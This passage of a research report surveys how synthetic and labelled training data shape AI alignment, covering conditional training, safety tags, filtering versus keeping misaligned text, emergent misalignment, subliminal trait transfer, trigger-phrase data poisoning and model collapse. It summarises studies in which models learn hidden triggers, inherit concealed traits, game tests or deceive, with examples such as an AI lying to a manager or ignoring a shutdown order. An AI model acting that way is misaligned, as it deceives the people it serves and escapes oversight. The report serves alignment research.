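Human review changes the calculation much more. If the advice conversations are about as long as the published power-grid one, roughly 1,200 tokens, the set would contain 2,500 of them. A specialist paid $75 an hour who spent four minutes on each would cost $12,500. This raises the price of the set to over $4,000 per million tokens, which is far above the limit if the alternative is a large set that nobody reads. If the developer wants a person to read every example in whichever set is used, checking the honeypot set's 28,000 transcripts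 would cost about $140,000 at the same rate, and probably more, because they are more than twice as long.

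## Experiments on including, labelling or removing misaligned behaviour

Nearly all the synthetic data described so far shows an AI behaving well, but the web text used alongside it in training contains fraud, insults and stories about rebellious machines. A developer can remove that material, leave it in or label it as bad. Most of the experiments support keeping some of it, although the results depend heavily on when and how the model is trained on it.

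### Marking passages as good or bad

The labelling method that did best in the 2023 experiments by Korbak and colleagues was conditional training. Software puts a "good" marker before each sentence or line of code that the automatic scorer rates above a threshold, and a "bad" marker before the others. The model trains on all of the text, including the markers. When people use the model, the software starts its text with the "good" marker and prevents it from producing the "bad" one.

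> ordinary training learns P(passage | earlier text)
>
> conditional training learns P(passage | earlier text, label)

Suppose one comment in ten on a forum is abusive. A model trained on the forum without labels will write abuse about a tenth of the time. With perfect labels, it learns to write abusive and non-abusive comments separately, and the developer uses only the non-abusive mode. The model still learns facts and vocabulary from the abusive comments, which it would miss if the developer filtered them out.

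In the toxicity test, the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.0141 for an ordinary model's output and 0.0011 for the conditionally trained model's. Filtering also reduced bad output well, but in the tests on personal information and Python style it reduced general ability more than any other method. The researchers then had another model write prompts meant to provoke bad output. On personal information, the conditionally trained model reached a given level of leakage only after ten rounds of these prompts, while a model that saw labels only in fine-tuning reached it after one. Scores were still getting worse in the tenth round, so the labels only slowed the attacks.

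The same scorer labelled the training text and graded the results, so any kind of abuse it couldn't detect would have received the "good" marker in training and then passed the test.

### Tags for human and AI speech

Dearnaley's 2024 proposal uses tags to record who is speaking. One pair encloses everything an AI says, thinks or does, and a second pair inside it encloses any human words the AI quotes. Text outside the AI tags counts as human. The software stops the model from generating such text, so the model can quote a bombing suspect but can't carry on in the suspect's voice. In the training data, the AI breaks off such a quotation before any dangerous detail and comments on what the human did wrong.

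Recording who is speaking is easier than judging every sentence, especially when a model has written the whole corpus. But the scheme then relies entirely on the text inside the AI tags, so if the generator depicts an AI lying to its operators, the lie carries the trusted tag.

Dearnaley suggests having several copies of the model check one another. If each copy slipped into human motives 1% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three would fail in about 0.03% of cases:

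> 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

He adds that this works only if the copies don't make the same mistakes. Copies trained on the same text probably would, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Rewriting and tagging harmful web text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test of labelling in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and combined labels with several kinds of synthetic text. In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, Dearnaley welcomed the results as confirmation of two of his suggestions, control tags and rewriting problematic text.

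The team used 10,000 ratings from a GPT-4 model to train a small classifier that scores web pages from 0 (safe) to 5. The classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model both scored the pages, and the team kept the higher score for each page. They filtered 600 billion tokens this way. Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote pages that scored between 1 and 3 in forms such as podcasts and classroom lessons. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a child asks a parent about the picture. The rewritten corpus has over 100 billion tokens. Generating them would cost between $9,000 and $260,000 at the rates of the FinePhrase and REWIRE projects.

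The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why. They also rewrote these conversations as articles, which they call moral education.

Finally, they inserted a warning marker at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text. During generation, the software takes several possible continuations and checks how likely the model is to produce the marker after each. It discards the half with the highest probability and chooses among the rest.

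After ordinary safety training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, the team then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and tested them on harmful requests again. From the third row on, each row of the table adds one component to the row above.

| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Average on nine ability tests |
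|---|---|---|
| Unmodified web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | not given |
| Moral education added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Warning markers added | about 8% | not given |

Removing all the unsafe pages made the model easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think this happened because the model had never seen harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it. The markers lowered the success rate of attacks by about 12 points, the rewritten pages by 10, the refusals by 8.5 and moral education by 5, although the paper credits moral education with the largest gain. The order in which the components were added also affects these figures, because later ones had fewer failures left to fix.

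The markers worked much less well when the team introduced them only in fine-tuning, and about 30% of harmful requests then succeeded. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the point in pretraining at which interventions began. With ordinary generation, the models often resisted misuse best when the interventions began after 20% to 60% of the tokens, following a phase of safe text only. With generation steered towards safety, starting at the beginning worked better. Developers who plan to rely on labels during generation should therefore probably add them from the first token.

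### Removing or adding text about misbehaving AI

Those experiments measure what a model will do for a malicious user, whereas Tice and colleagues studied the AI's own conduct, using the two-option questions described earlier. They trained one model on text with most discussion of AI removed and others on documents in which AIs choose the bad option, in addition to their model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. The table gives misalignment rates on the questions that had matching documents.

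| Text about AI in the training data | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Filtering also lowered the base model's rate on the held-back questions from 40% to 22%, but most of this advantage disappeared after post-training.

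It is hard to know which removals helped, because the filtered model had read less about AI in general as well as less about malicious AI. The team designed the blocklist to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of conflict between humans and other intelligent beings, and accepted many false alarms. For example, it flagged a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI. Technical terms such as "machine learning" were among the most common triggers.

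Documents about good conduct had a much larger effect than filtering, lowering the base model's rate to 9%. Many of these documents also describe the bad option, because the AI in them considers it before rejecting it. A model can evidently learn about misbehaviour from text written to discourage it.

The base model trained with misaligned documents throughout was slightly worse than the one trained on ordinary text, but it was 8 points better after identical post-training. The model given misaligned documents late in training was about 10 points worse after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make that conduct easier for post-training to target.

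That explanation is incomplete, because the model trained on misaligned documents from the start began to improve early in midtraining, before any post-training, while it was still being trained on more of them. The team found no error that would account for this, and they trained each model only once. Even if the effect is real, the model trained on aligned documents had a rate of 13% after the same post-training, about half that of the best model trained on misaligned ones.

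### Why bad examples might make correction easier

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for the idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text, roughly 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of posts from the forum 4chan, up to 25% of the total. They trained two models on each mixture.

Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the model's internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions to put them in, so the directions overlap. The team measures a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other:

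> entanglement of concept i = the largest |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j

Here each v is a direction of length 1. Suppose a developer makes a model less toxic by pushing its activity 10 units away from the toxicity direction. If that direction has an overlap of 0.9 with an unrelated concept, the push also moves the activity 9 units along the unrelated concept's direction, which damages the model. In a toy model, adding more examples of a rare pattern reduced its entanglement. Training on more toxic text may do the same for toxicity.

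The results for the larger models fit this account. Including 10% 4chan posts in the training data raised the base model's toxicity score from 41 to 50 out of 100 on one test. Weak steering against toxicity then lowered the score to 16, compared with 36 for the model trained on clean text, and had almost the same effect on both models' general language ability. After preference training, the scores were 27 with the 4chan posts and 39 without them. The posts made little difference after supervised fine-tuning, when the scores were 38 and 39. The advantage under steering began to shrink when 4chan posts made up more than about 10% of the data.

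Li, Chen and colleagues also added toxicity labels to the clean text, which gave scores of 19 or 22, depending on the form of the label. This was a weak test of labelling, because clean text has little toxicity to label. They did not try labels on the 4chan posts.

An insult is also easier to recognise than most misconduct by an AI, so the finding may not carry over to such misconduct. Toxicity is usually clear from a single sentence, while deception depends on what the speaker knows and wants.

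### When narrow bad examples spread

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful reply can also make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Betley and others described this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025.

Tice and colleagues tested whether pretraining on documents about well-behaved AIs stops narrow fine-tuning from making a model broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned four of their models on ordinary questions with subtly harmful answers about medicine, investment or extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, that model recommended absolute censorship when the researchers asked what it would do as ruler of the world. None of the pretraining mixtures consistently reduced the misalignment.

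If 1% of a model's training data shows bad behaviour, and that 1% consists of an assistant's replies on one subject, the harm may spread to other subjects. This complicates one of Dearnaley's arguments for pretraining on labelled examples. In *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, he reasons that a model trained on 99% good and 1% bad behaviour should behave well about 99% of the time, at least in situations like those in the training data. That may still hold on average.

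The context in which a model sees misaligned behaviour during training can limit how far that behaviour spreads. Tice and colleagues point to research on inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. A model trained this way is less likely to show the behaviour when nobody asks for it.

A plausible explanation is that the request leaves the model with less to learn. Training changes a model more when the model gave the text a low probability, p. The usual measure of this is the loss, −ln p. Suppose a model would give a dangerous answer to a health question 1% of the time, but 50% of the time if the prompt asks for dangerous advice. The request lowers the loss on that answer from 4.6 to 0.7. Because the request already makes the answer much more likely, training would change less about how the model behaves without the request.

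The "bad" marker in conditional training may work similarly, by tying the bad behaviour to the marker. It is not yet known whether this prevents emergent misalignment when developers do it in pretraining. Anyone who can insert the marker can also use it to trigger the bad behaviour. A company can block the marker on its own servers, but not in copies of the model that people have downloaded.

### The cost of labelling 15 trillion tokens

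A model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, so the chip time for labelling is roughly:

> chip-hours = 2 × scorer's parameters × tokens ÷ (operations per second × 3,600)

Tice and colleagues reached 449 trillion operations per second on each chip during training. At that speed, a classifier with 124 million parameters, the size Korbak and colleagues used for toxicity, would process 15 trillion tokens in about 2,300 hours on one chip. That would cost $6,800 at the late-November 2026 rental price of $2.95 an hour. Small classifiers use chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of the speed it would cost only $68,000.

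A language model also has to read instructions and write a verdict for each document. The estimates in the table are for 1,000-token documents, each with 500 tokens of instructions and a 20-token verdict, and use November 2026 batch prices for the Claude models. The last column covers only the 9.3% of text that a blocklist like the one above would flag.

| Scorer | All 15 trillion tokens | Flagged text only |
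|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 124 million parameters | $6,800 | $630 |
| Open language model, 7 billion parameters | $575,000 | $53,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $1.2 million | $112,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $96 million | $8.9 million |

Without caching, including a 30,000-token constitution in the instructions would raise the cost of labelling the whole corpus with Haiku to $23 million. Running the blocklist first would save money when the labels concern only the behaviour of AI systems.

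Labelling usually takes little computing compared with training. For each token, labelling takes about two operations per parameter of the scorer, and training takes about six per parameter of the model being trained. The ratio of labelling to training is therefore the scorer's size divided by three times the model's size. For the small classifier and a model of 100 billion parameters, that is 0.04%. In the 2023 experiments the scorer and the model were the same size, so labelling for toxicity would have needed about a third as much computing as training.

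### How ambiguous conduct gets the wrong label

Scorers can mistake harmless text for harmful text. When Maini and colleagues tested language models as scorers, Llama 3.1 8B gave a 4 to an article about a student's motorised sunglasses. The article opens with a joke about a glowing ball in the sky that sends out radiation, which the model misread as a suggestion of self-harm. A smaller Llama model gave a 3 to a regional climate forecast, citing "Financial Advice and Harmful Activity".

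Conduct is harder to score than subject matter. The following passage is invented.

> The payments system at a haulage firm received an order to send £40,000 to a new supplier whose address was the depot manager's house. The system held the payment and wrote to the finance director. When the manager asked about the money, it told him the bank was running slowly.

A classifier that reads one sentence at a time would probably label the last sentence "good", because it is recognisable as a lie only alongside the sentence before it. The model in training would then learn to associate deceiving a user with good behaviour.

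A language model that reads the whole story should detect the lie, but it must also judge whether the system was right to contact the director. One developer might want an AI to report suspected fraud, while another might want it to raise the matter first with the person who gave the order. Under either policy, a single label for the document can't be right if the developer approves of holding the payment but disapproves of the lie.

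Suppose 1% of passages are bad, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. In a million passages, it would correctly flag 9,000 and wrongly flag 49,500, so about 85% of the flagged passages would be harmless. Filtering would discard those harmless passages, while conditional training would still let the model learn from them, which is a good reason to prefer labels when the classifier is unreliable.

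The 1,000 bad passages that the classifier missed would carry the "good" marker. They are 0.1% of the total, but the same share of a 15-trillion-token corpus would be 15 billion tokens, nearly three times as much as all the synthetic text used to train Tice and colleagues' main model. Scattered mistakes may do little harm, but if the classifier regularly labelled one kind of bad conduct as good, such as lying to a dishonest manager, the model would be consistently trained towards that conduct.

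Developers don't have to label everything. Korbak and colleagues left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which slightly improved general ability and hardly affected behaviour. A developer could leave doubtful cases unlabelled until a person has looked at them.

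## Inspections of generated data and the faults they find

In 2026 a research team at Google DeepMind wanted Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The team generated conversations in which a user makes a vague request and the assistant asks what they mean. After training, the model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" Each conversation was reasonable, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had no reason to reject any.

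### How Google DeepMind made its data

The team started with a short list of traits that Gemini should have. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model, then wrote documents and conversations. The documents were Reddit threads, blog posts, emails and research papers, written as if from a world where Gemini already has the traits. The conversations showed an assistant acting on those traits.

The team based its process for conversations on the one Anthropic used for difficult advice. It used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write the conversations and replaced the constitution with the list of traits. When revising the user's message, the team found it useful to first generate a reply with no special instructions. If that reply was full of platitudes, the critic could change the message so that a good answer had to address the details.

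After Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and refined the replies, a grader removed unrealistic or poor conversations, and software removed prompts that were too similar to each other.

The conversations improved the model's results on all four safety tests described earlier. In one of those tests, an auditor model tries for five turns to make Gemini violate a trait, choosing at each turn whether to press harder or change approach. Multiple turns can reveal faults that a single question can't, such as giving up an opinion whenever the user disagrees.

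Training on documents improved most of the scores but not all, and often added to the gains from the conversations. Before that, several people had worked for weeks without useful results, and many of the early models lost much of their general ability. The team suspects that it started from the wrong model. At first it trained a finished chat model on documents, which may have weakened the model's ability to chat. Starting from a pretrained model seemed to help.

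The early failures were also hard to diagnose because in some tests the right response is to refuse a harmful command, and a model that has lost the ability to use its tools doesn't carry out the command either.

Several other changes separated the document sets that worked from those that didn't. Before writing, the generator had to plan which trait the document would show, what Gemini would do because of it, and how a reader would learn the reason. The critic became harsher and ideally rewrote the whole document. The most successful list of traits also explained how to weigh traits against each other and when not to follow them. The team didn't test each change separately, so these are best read as advice from experience.

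That experience also led to the recommendation to save the best model for critique and rewriting. Some bad choices become obvious only once there is a draft to read, and judging a draft may be easier than writing one. In the team's experience, a model's rewrite of even a bad draft can be better than its own single attempt, as long as it is allowed to replace the whole text.

At the November 2026 batch prices, drafting and rewriting a million tokens with Claude Fable 5.2 costs $44, excluding the constitution and any reasoning. Using Claude Haiku 5.5 for the drafts lowers the cost to about $24. The saving is worthwhile but limited, because most of the remaining cost is for Fable's rewriting.

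### A fault that no single example shows

The clarification fault arises when every request in the dataset is vague. Suppose a dataset has 5,000 conversations, and in each one the assistant responds to a vague request with a question. A model can predict all of them by learning to ask when a request is vague or by learning to ask every time, and nothing in the data contradicts the second rule. Adding 5,000 clear requests with direct answers would make that rule wrong half the time.

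Google DeepMind's team had more success when it mixed the synthetic conversations with ordinary chat data. Training on synthetic data alone, after ordinary training had finished, was much more likely to cause strange behaviour. In one case the synthetic conversations contained no tool calls, and the model became worse at using tools. Such a model may invent a reason for not using a tool, which a grader can mistake for a principled refusal.

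Released models have faults of this kind too. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, examined models including Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, but a model also learns accidental features of each one. For example, if the questions in one format nearly always contain a false claim, the model may learn to reject whatever comes in that format. Murray and colleagues found models rejecting true facts because of the question's phrasing.

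Google DeepMind built a three-step procedure to find such patterns before training.

1. Scan: a model reads batches of conversations and lists the structures, turns of phrase and behaviours that recur in each batch.
2. Cluster: the procedure merges patterns that are really the same and drops any that turned up in only one scan.
3. Count: a grader looks for each remaining pattern in a larger sample, using both a loose and a strict definition.

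Checking 10,000 conversations of 1,200 tokens each for 30 patterns would cost about $20 with Haiku 5.5, even if the grader rereads every conversation for each pattern. Training a model to discover the same problem would cost far more. However, the procedure depends on a model flagging the pattern in the first scan, and a model may not flag its own habits.

The team used the procedure when Gemini began to do worse on the test in which it plays therapist to a deluded client. Too many of the training replies opened by validating the user's feelings, and the researchers suspected that this led the model to accept the client's delusions. To check, they removed those conversations and retrained the model. In a separate run, they removed conversations where the assistant's first sentence directly agreed or disagreed with the user's premise. Each pattern appeared in more than 20% of the original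 data.

| Pattern in the model's replies | Trained on all the conversations | Trained without the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Opens by agreeing or disagreeing directly | 52% | 41% |
| Opens by validating the user's feelings | 26% | 20% |

Neither removal made much difference on the therapist test, so the suspected cause was probably wrong. All three models did much better than a model with no synthetic training. The model had still picked up the openings from the data, but a developer who looked only at the safety scores would not have known.

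Filtering also reduced each habit by less than a quarter. The rest may have come from the ordinary chat data or from examples that the filter missed. Discarding a fifth of a dataset for a six-point change is wasteful if the conversations are otherwise good, and rewriting their opening sentences might work as well.

### Common faults and the instructions against them

Other faults are visible in a single document or a handful. The table gives examples that two teams found in their own data, and what they told the generator to do instead.

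| Fault | Example | Instruction | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock names | Chen, Johnson, Miller, Smith, Martinez, Sarah, Emily | Choose unusual, memorable names | Kutasov and colleagues |
| Stock openings | System prompts that start "You are", users who start "Hi there" | Vary the phrasing and write as a real person would | Kutasov and colleagues |
| Invented facts | Experts with credentials, links to made-up websites | Leave out details about the outside world | Kutasov and colleagues |
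| Implausible scenarios | The model is president of the United States | Make the scenario believable or openly ask for role play | Kutasov and colleagues |
| Propaganda | Corporate praise of the model with little to support it | Avoid the tone | Google DeepMind |
| Conversion stories | A critic of Gemini has an epiphany and sees that it was right | Avoid the plot | Google DeepMind |

A name like Chen does no harm in a single story, and a David Chen appears in the emails of Anthropic's own blackmail test. Invented facts are a worse fault, especially in documents, because the model may later repeat them.

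Another fault is the conversion story, in which a believable character spends most of the document explaining why Gemini acted badly and has a change of heart only at the end. The team thinks this muddled the lesson, because the model trains on the criticism as well as the ending. A document could leave out the conversion and still be critical of the AI, and a critic who isn't won over is more realistic.

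Developers probably have to make new lists like these for each generator. Google DeepMind expects different models to overuse different patterns. Banning one pattern can also create another. For example, a model told to avoid the name Sarah Chen may use the same "unusual" name every time. Developers therefore need to count patterns again after changing the instructions, especially if they plan to train later generators on the output, because variety can shrink with each generation of models.

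### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A person can see the faults above by reading enough of the data, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and others, 2025) describes a fault that may be invisible. The researchers told a model that it loved owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026). Misaligned models also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations.

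Gisler and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the rewriting stage of an alignment pipeline. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a certain animal and had it paraphrase sentences about other things. A judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words connected with the animal. They then trained a copy of the model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model without that instruction.

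Training on paraphrases written by a model that preferred dolphins raised the trained model's own preference for dolphins by 19 points. The effect was 11 points for eagles, two or three for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18 points. A faithful paraphrase can apparently still pass on a preference of the model that wrote it.

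Anthropic and Google DeepMind deliberately use a similar arrangement when they give the generator temporary instructions about its character. If some of that character passes through the text undetected, it may help. The danger arises when the generator has a trait its developers don't know about.

Not all researchers agree on how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small add-on to the model's weights and leaves the weights themselves unchanged. In one experiment, 9% of a model's answers named wolves before training. The share rose to 50% with an add-on of moderate size, but only to 10% with a much larger one. When the researchers tested the moderate add-on without the system prompt they had used in training, the share fell to 13%. In their experiments, the effect disappeared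 when they trained all of the weights.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) saw a trait pass to a small Google model when they trained all of its weights, though in most of those runs it disappeared later in training. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding, but the effect's strength varied with the trait and the task, and some models didn't show it at all. The effect seems real but unreliable. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they provide little evidence about adding a large corpus of documents during pretraining.

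The evidence is also strongest when the generator and the model in training are copies of the same model. Tice and colleagues trained their own model on data from several companies' models, so the risk was probably small. Anthropic's advice conversations are closer to this case, since Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote them and was trained on them.

Graders may need the same scrutiny as generators. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge model's hidden trait can pass to another model through the judge's scores alone. Inspecting the text does not protect against this. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from and testing the generator itself for unwanted traits, which is also much less work than reading millions of documents.

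### When clean data strengthens bad data

Clarke and colleagues found cases where adding good examples to a dataset increased the effect of a few bad ones. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. A new model trained on the combined set answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

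Bad behavior showed the same effect, though it was smaller. The bad examples showed an assistant gaming a test under a system prompt that asked it to, much like the inoculation prompts described earlier. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When four-fifths of the examples were clean and had an ordinary prompt, the rate under the gaming prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate under the ordinary prompt hardly changed.

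Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical model of the effect:

> L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

L is the share of the trait that the model shows when the trigger (here, the name Michael) is present, p is the number of bad examples, and n is the number of clean ones. The variable q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the bad ones, from 0 for unrelated text to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

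With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 bad lists alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated text leaves it at 3%. In the bad lists, the name and the number task always occur together, and the model links German more easily to the task than to the name. Nobody sees the result, because the task doesn't come up in normal conversation. The clean lists show that the task doesn't call for German, so the model links German to the name instead.

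This is also why clear questions with direct answers should fix the clarification fault. They show the model that it should ask for clarification when a request is vague, not in conversation generally. Contrasting examples encourage a model to link a behaviour to whatever feature distinguishes them. That helps when the developer intended the link, but does harm when the feature is accidental, such as a template that only one of several generators uses.

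A corpus from six generators could easily contain such an accident. For example, one generator might tend to excuse deception and also begin every story in the same way, while the other five do neither. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal the source before mixing the data, but they have not tested this. Their evidence comes from small models fine-tuned on data built for the purpose.

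A developer can't always judge a batch of data without looking at the rest of the training set. Harmful training data can also pass a screen meant to catch it, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

### How many faulty documents a grader leaves

Even a good grader leaves many faults in a large corpus. If a developer generates 15 million documents meant to show an AI behaving well, 1% of them are faulty, and the grader catches 95% of the faulty ones, 7,500 faulty documents remain.

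> 15,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 7,500

The 7,500 faulty documents that remain are hard to find by reading, because they make up only about one document in 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain none of them about 60% of the time. A second grader that also caught 95% of faulty documents would leave 375 if its mistakes were independent of the first grader's. But if half of the 7,500 have faults that neither grader recognises, more than 3,900 would remain.

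These numbers look alarming next to research on deliberate attacks. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, planting documents in the training data in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

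The developer's 7,500 faulty documents are 30 times as many. The grader would have to catch more than 99.8% of the faults to leave fewer than 250. However, the two kinds of document affect a model very differently.

All 250 poisoned documents train the model to give the same response to the same phrase, whereas random mistakes might include an AI that flatters a customer, one that hides a log file and one that ignores a shutdown order. Roughly, each document can be treated as one step that moves the model in some direction. After 7,500 steps, the model would be 7,500 steps from where it began if they all went the same way, but typically only about 87 (√7,500) if their directions were unrelated. This exaggerates the difference, since all of the faulty documents show an AI behaving badly and so have something in common.

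The trigger phrase in the poisoned documents also appears nowhere else in the training data, so no clean document shows the model a normal response to it. By contrast, if one story has an AI hiding a log file, the data also contains thousands in which an AI in a similar position does not. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from both the bad and the clean lists in the German experiment, the effect dropped to zero in all nine settings they tried.

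Without a trigger, the proportion of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the extent of a model's broad misalignment depended on the fraction of incorrect answers in its fine-tuning data. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect advice. Their charts show noticeable moral misalignment only when more than 75% of the advice on finance, health or law was wrong. That exact threshold is unreliable, because they also write that 10% to 25% incorrect advice made dangerous answers about ten times as common. Both figures are far above the 0.05% in the example.

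Scattered mistakes at that rate are therefore unlikely to do much damage, but the same number could do much more if they were alike. Suppose the 15 million documents came from 2,671 situations, the number Tice and colleagues used, with about 5,600 documents for each. If the generator and the grader misread one situation in the same way, every document about it could be wrong and still pass. Those errors would make up only three-quarters of the 7,500, yet the model would never see the right behaviour in that situation. This would have much in common with data poisoning, though it would be unintentional.

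Souly and colleagues' number still wouldn't apply directly. Producing gibberish is simple to learn, and they leave open whether more complex behaviour takes more documents. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar attack. They did not test whether an attack planted in pretraining would survive post-training.

Developers can look for concentrated errors without much more reading by having a specialist read one document from each situation. This takes about as much work as checking the original questions, and the sample will include any situation where every document is wrong. A purely random sample of the same size would miss more than a third of the situations.

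## Theory and large-scale experiments on training models on model output

If inspection misses a fault in the training data, the fault can pass to later models, because a model trained on that data may write or grade the data for the next one. Anthropic already has Claude write training data for Claude. Theorists have studied what happens when models train on model output for many generations, and their best-known result is discouraging.

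### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe what happens when each model in a chain is trained on the previous model's output. The models gradually lose information about the original data, a process they call model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and later the output becomes nearly uniform.

The simplest example uses no language model. A statistician draws 100 numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and estimates its mean and variance. She throws the numbers away, draws 100 new ones from the fitted curve, fits again and repeats. Each fit measures the spread around the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the estimate is slightly too small on average. With n numbers per round:

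> expected variance after k rounds = original variance × ((n − 1) ÷ n)ᵏ

For n = 100, about 37% of the variance remains after 100 rounds, so the standard deviation is about 60% of its original value. At the start, one number in 370 lay more than three standard deviations from the mean. If the mean stays where it was, only one in 1.4 million now lies that far from it.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias from the variance estimate, and Shumailov and colleagues use this version in their theorem. The average variance across runs then stays constant, but the variance within each run still converges to zero with probability 1. This happens because chance errors multiply, so a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting value. Most runs shrink, while a few reach a variance large enough to keep the average constant. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36% of its original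 variance after 100 rounds with the correction and 13% without it.

Collapse is slow when the samples are large. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show that the number of rounds it takes grows roughly in proportion to n. With 15 million samples, losing 63% of the variance would take about 15 million rounds. Rare items go much sooner, because their survival depends on how often they occurred in the original data. If a word occurred λ times, then

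> chance that it survives k rounds ≥ 1 − e^(−λ/k)

If the same rule holds for kinds of document, a dilemma that appears in 500 documents is almost certain to survive ten rounds, but one that appears in five is guaranteed only a 39% chance. Rare cases, such as a grumpy podcast host who distrusts Anthropic, would be among the first to disappear. Alignment data depends on these cases, because ordinary chat training already covers common situations.

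Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter language model on Wikipedia text, then fine-tuned each later generation on text the previous one had produced. The models got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, but only slightly when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round.

### Keeping the original data

The theory assumes that each generation's output replaces the previous data, but developers usually add to their data instead. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two policies by training chains of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on 470 million tokens of children's stories. The models got worse every generation when new output replaced the old data. When the researchers kept the original stories and every later batch of generated stories, the models stayed as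 good or improved slightly.

A simple linear model explains the difference. Replacement adds the same amount of error each round, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, each new batch is a smaller share of the data, and round i adds only 1/i² as much error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the final error is at most 1.65 times that of the first model.

This depends on keeping the original data in the training set. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues replaced the data but let each new set grow to the size of the accumulated one, the models still got worse, though more slowly. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves for the bell-curve example that replacement avoids the loss of variance only if the sets grow faster than linearly. Even with accumulation, image models trained on pictures of faces slowly lost details such as glasses.

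For alignment, it is less clear what counts as the original data. Ordinary web text stays in the mixture, but it contains few examples of the conduct that developers want. The children's stories suggest that the original data need not be human-written, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote them. A developer could therefore keep a first corpus that specialists had checked, along with the constitution, which Anthropic's pipeline gives to the generator each time. If the developer later revises the constitution, however, training on the old documents would still teach the model the previous version.

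### Selecting outputs with a checker

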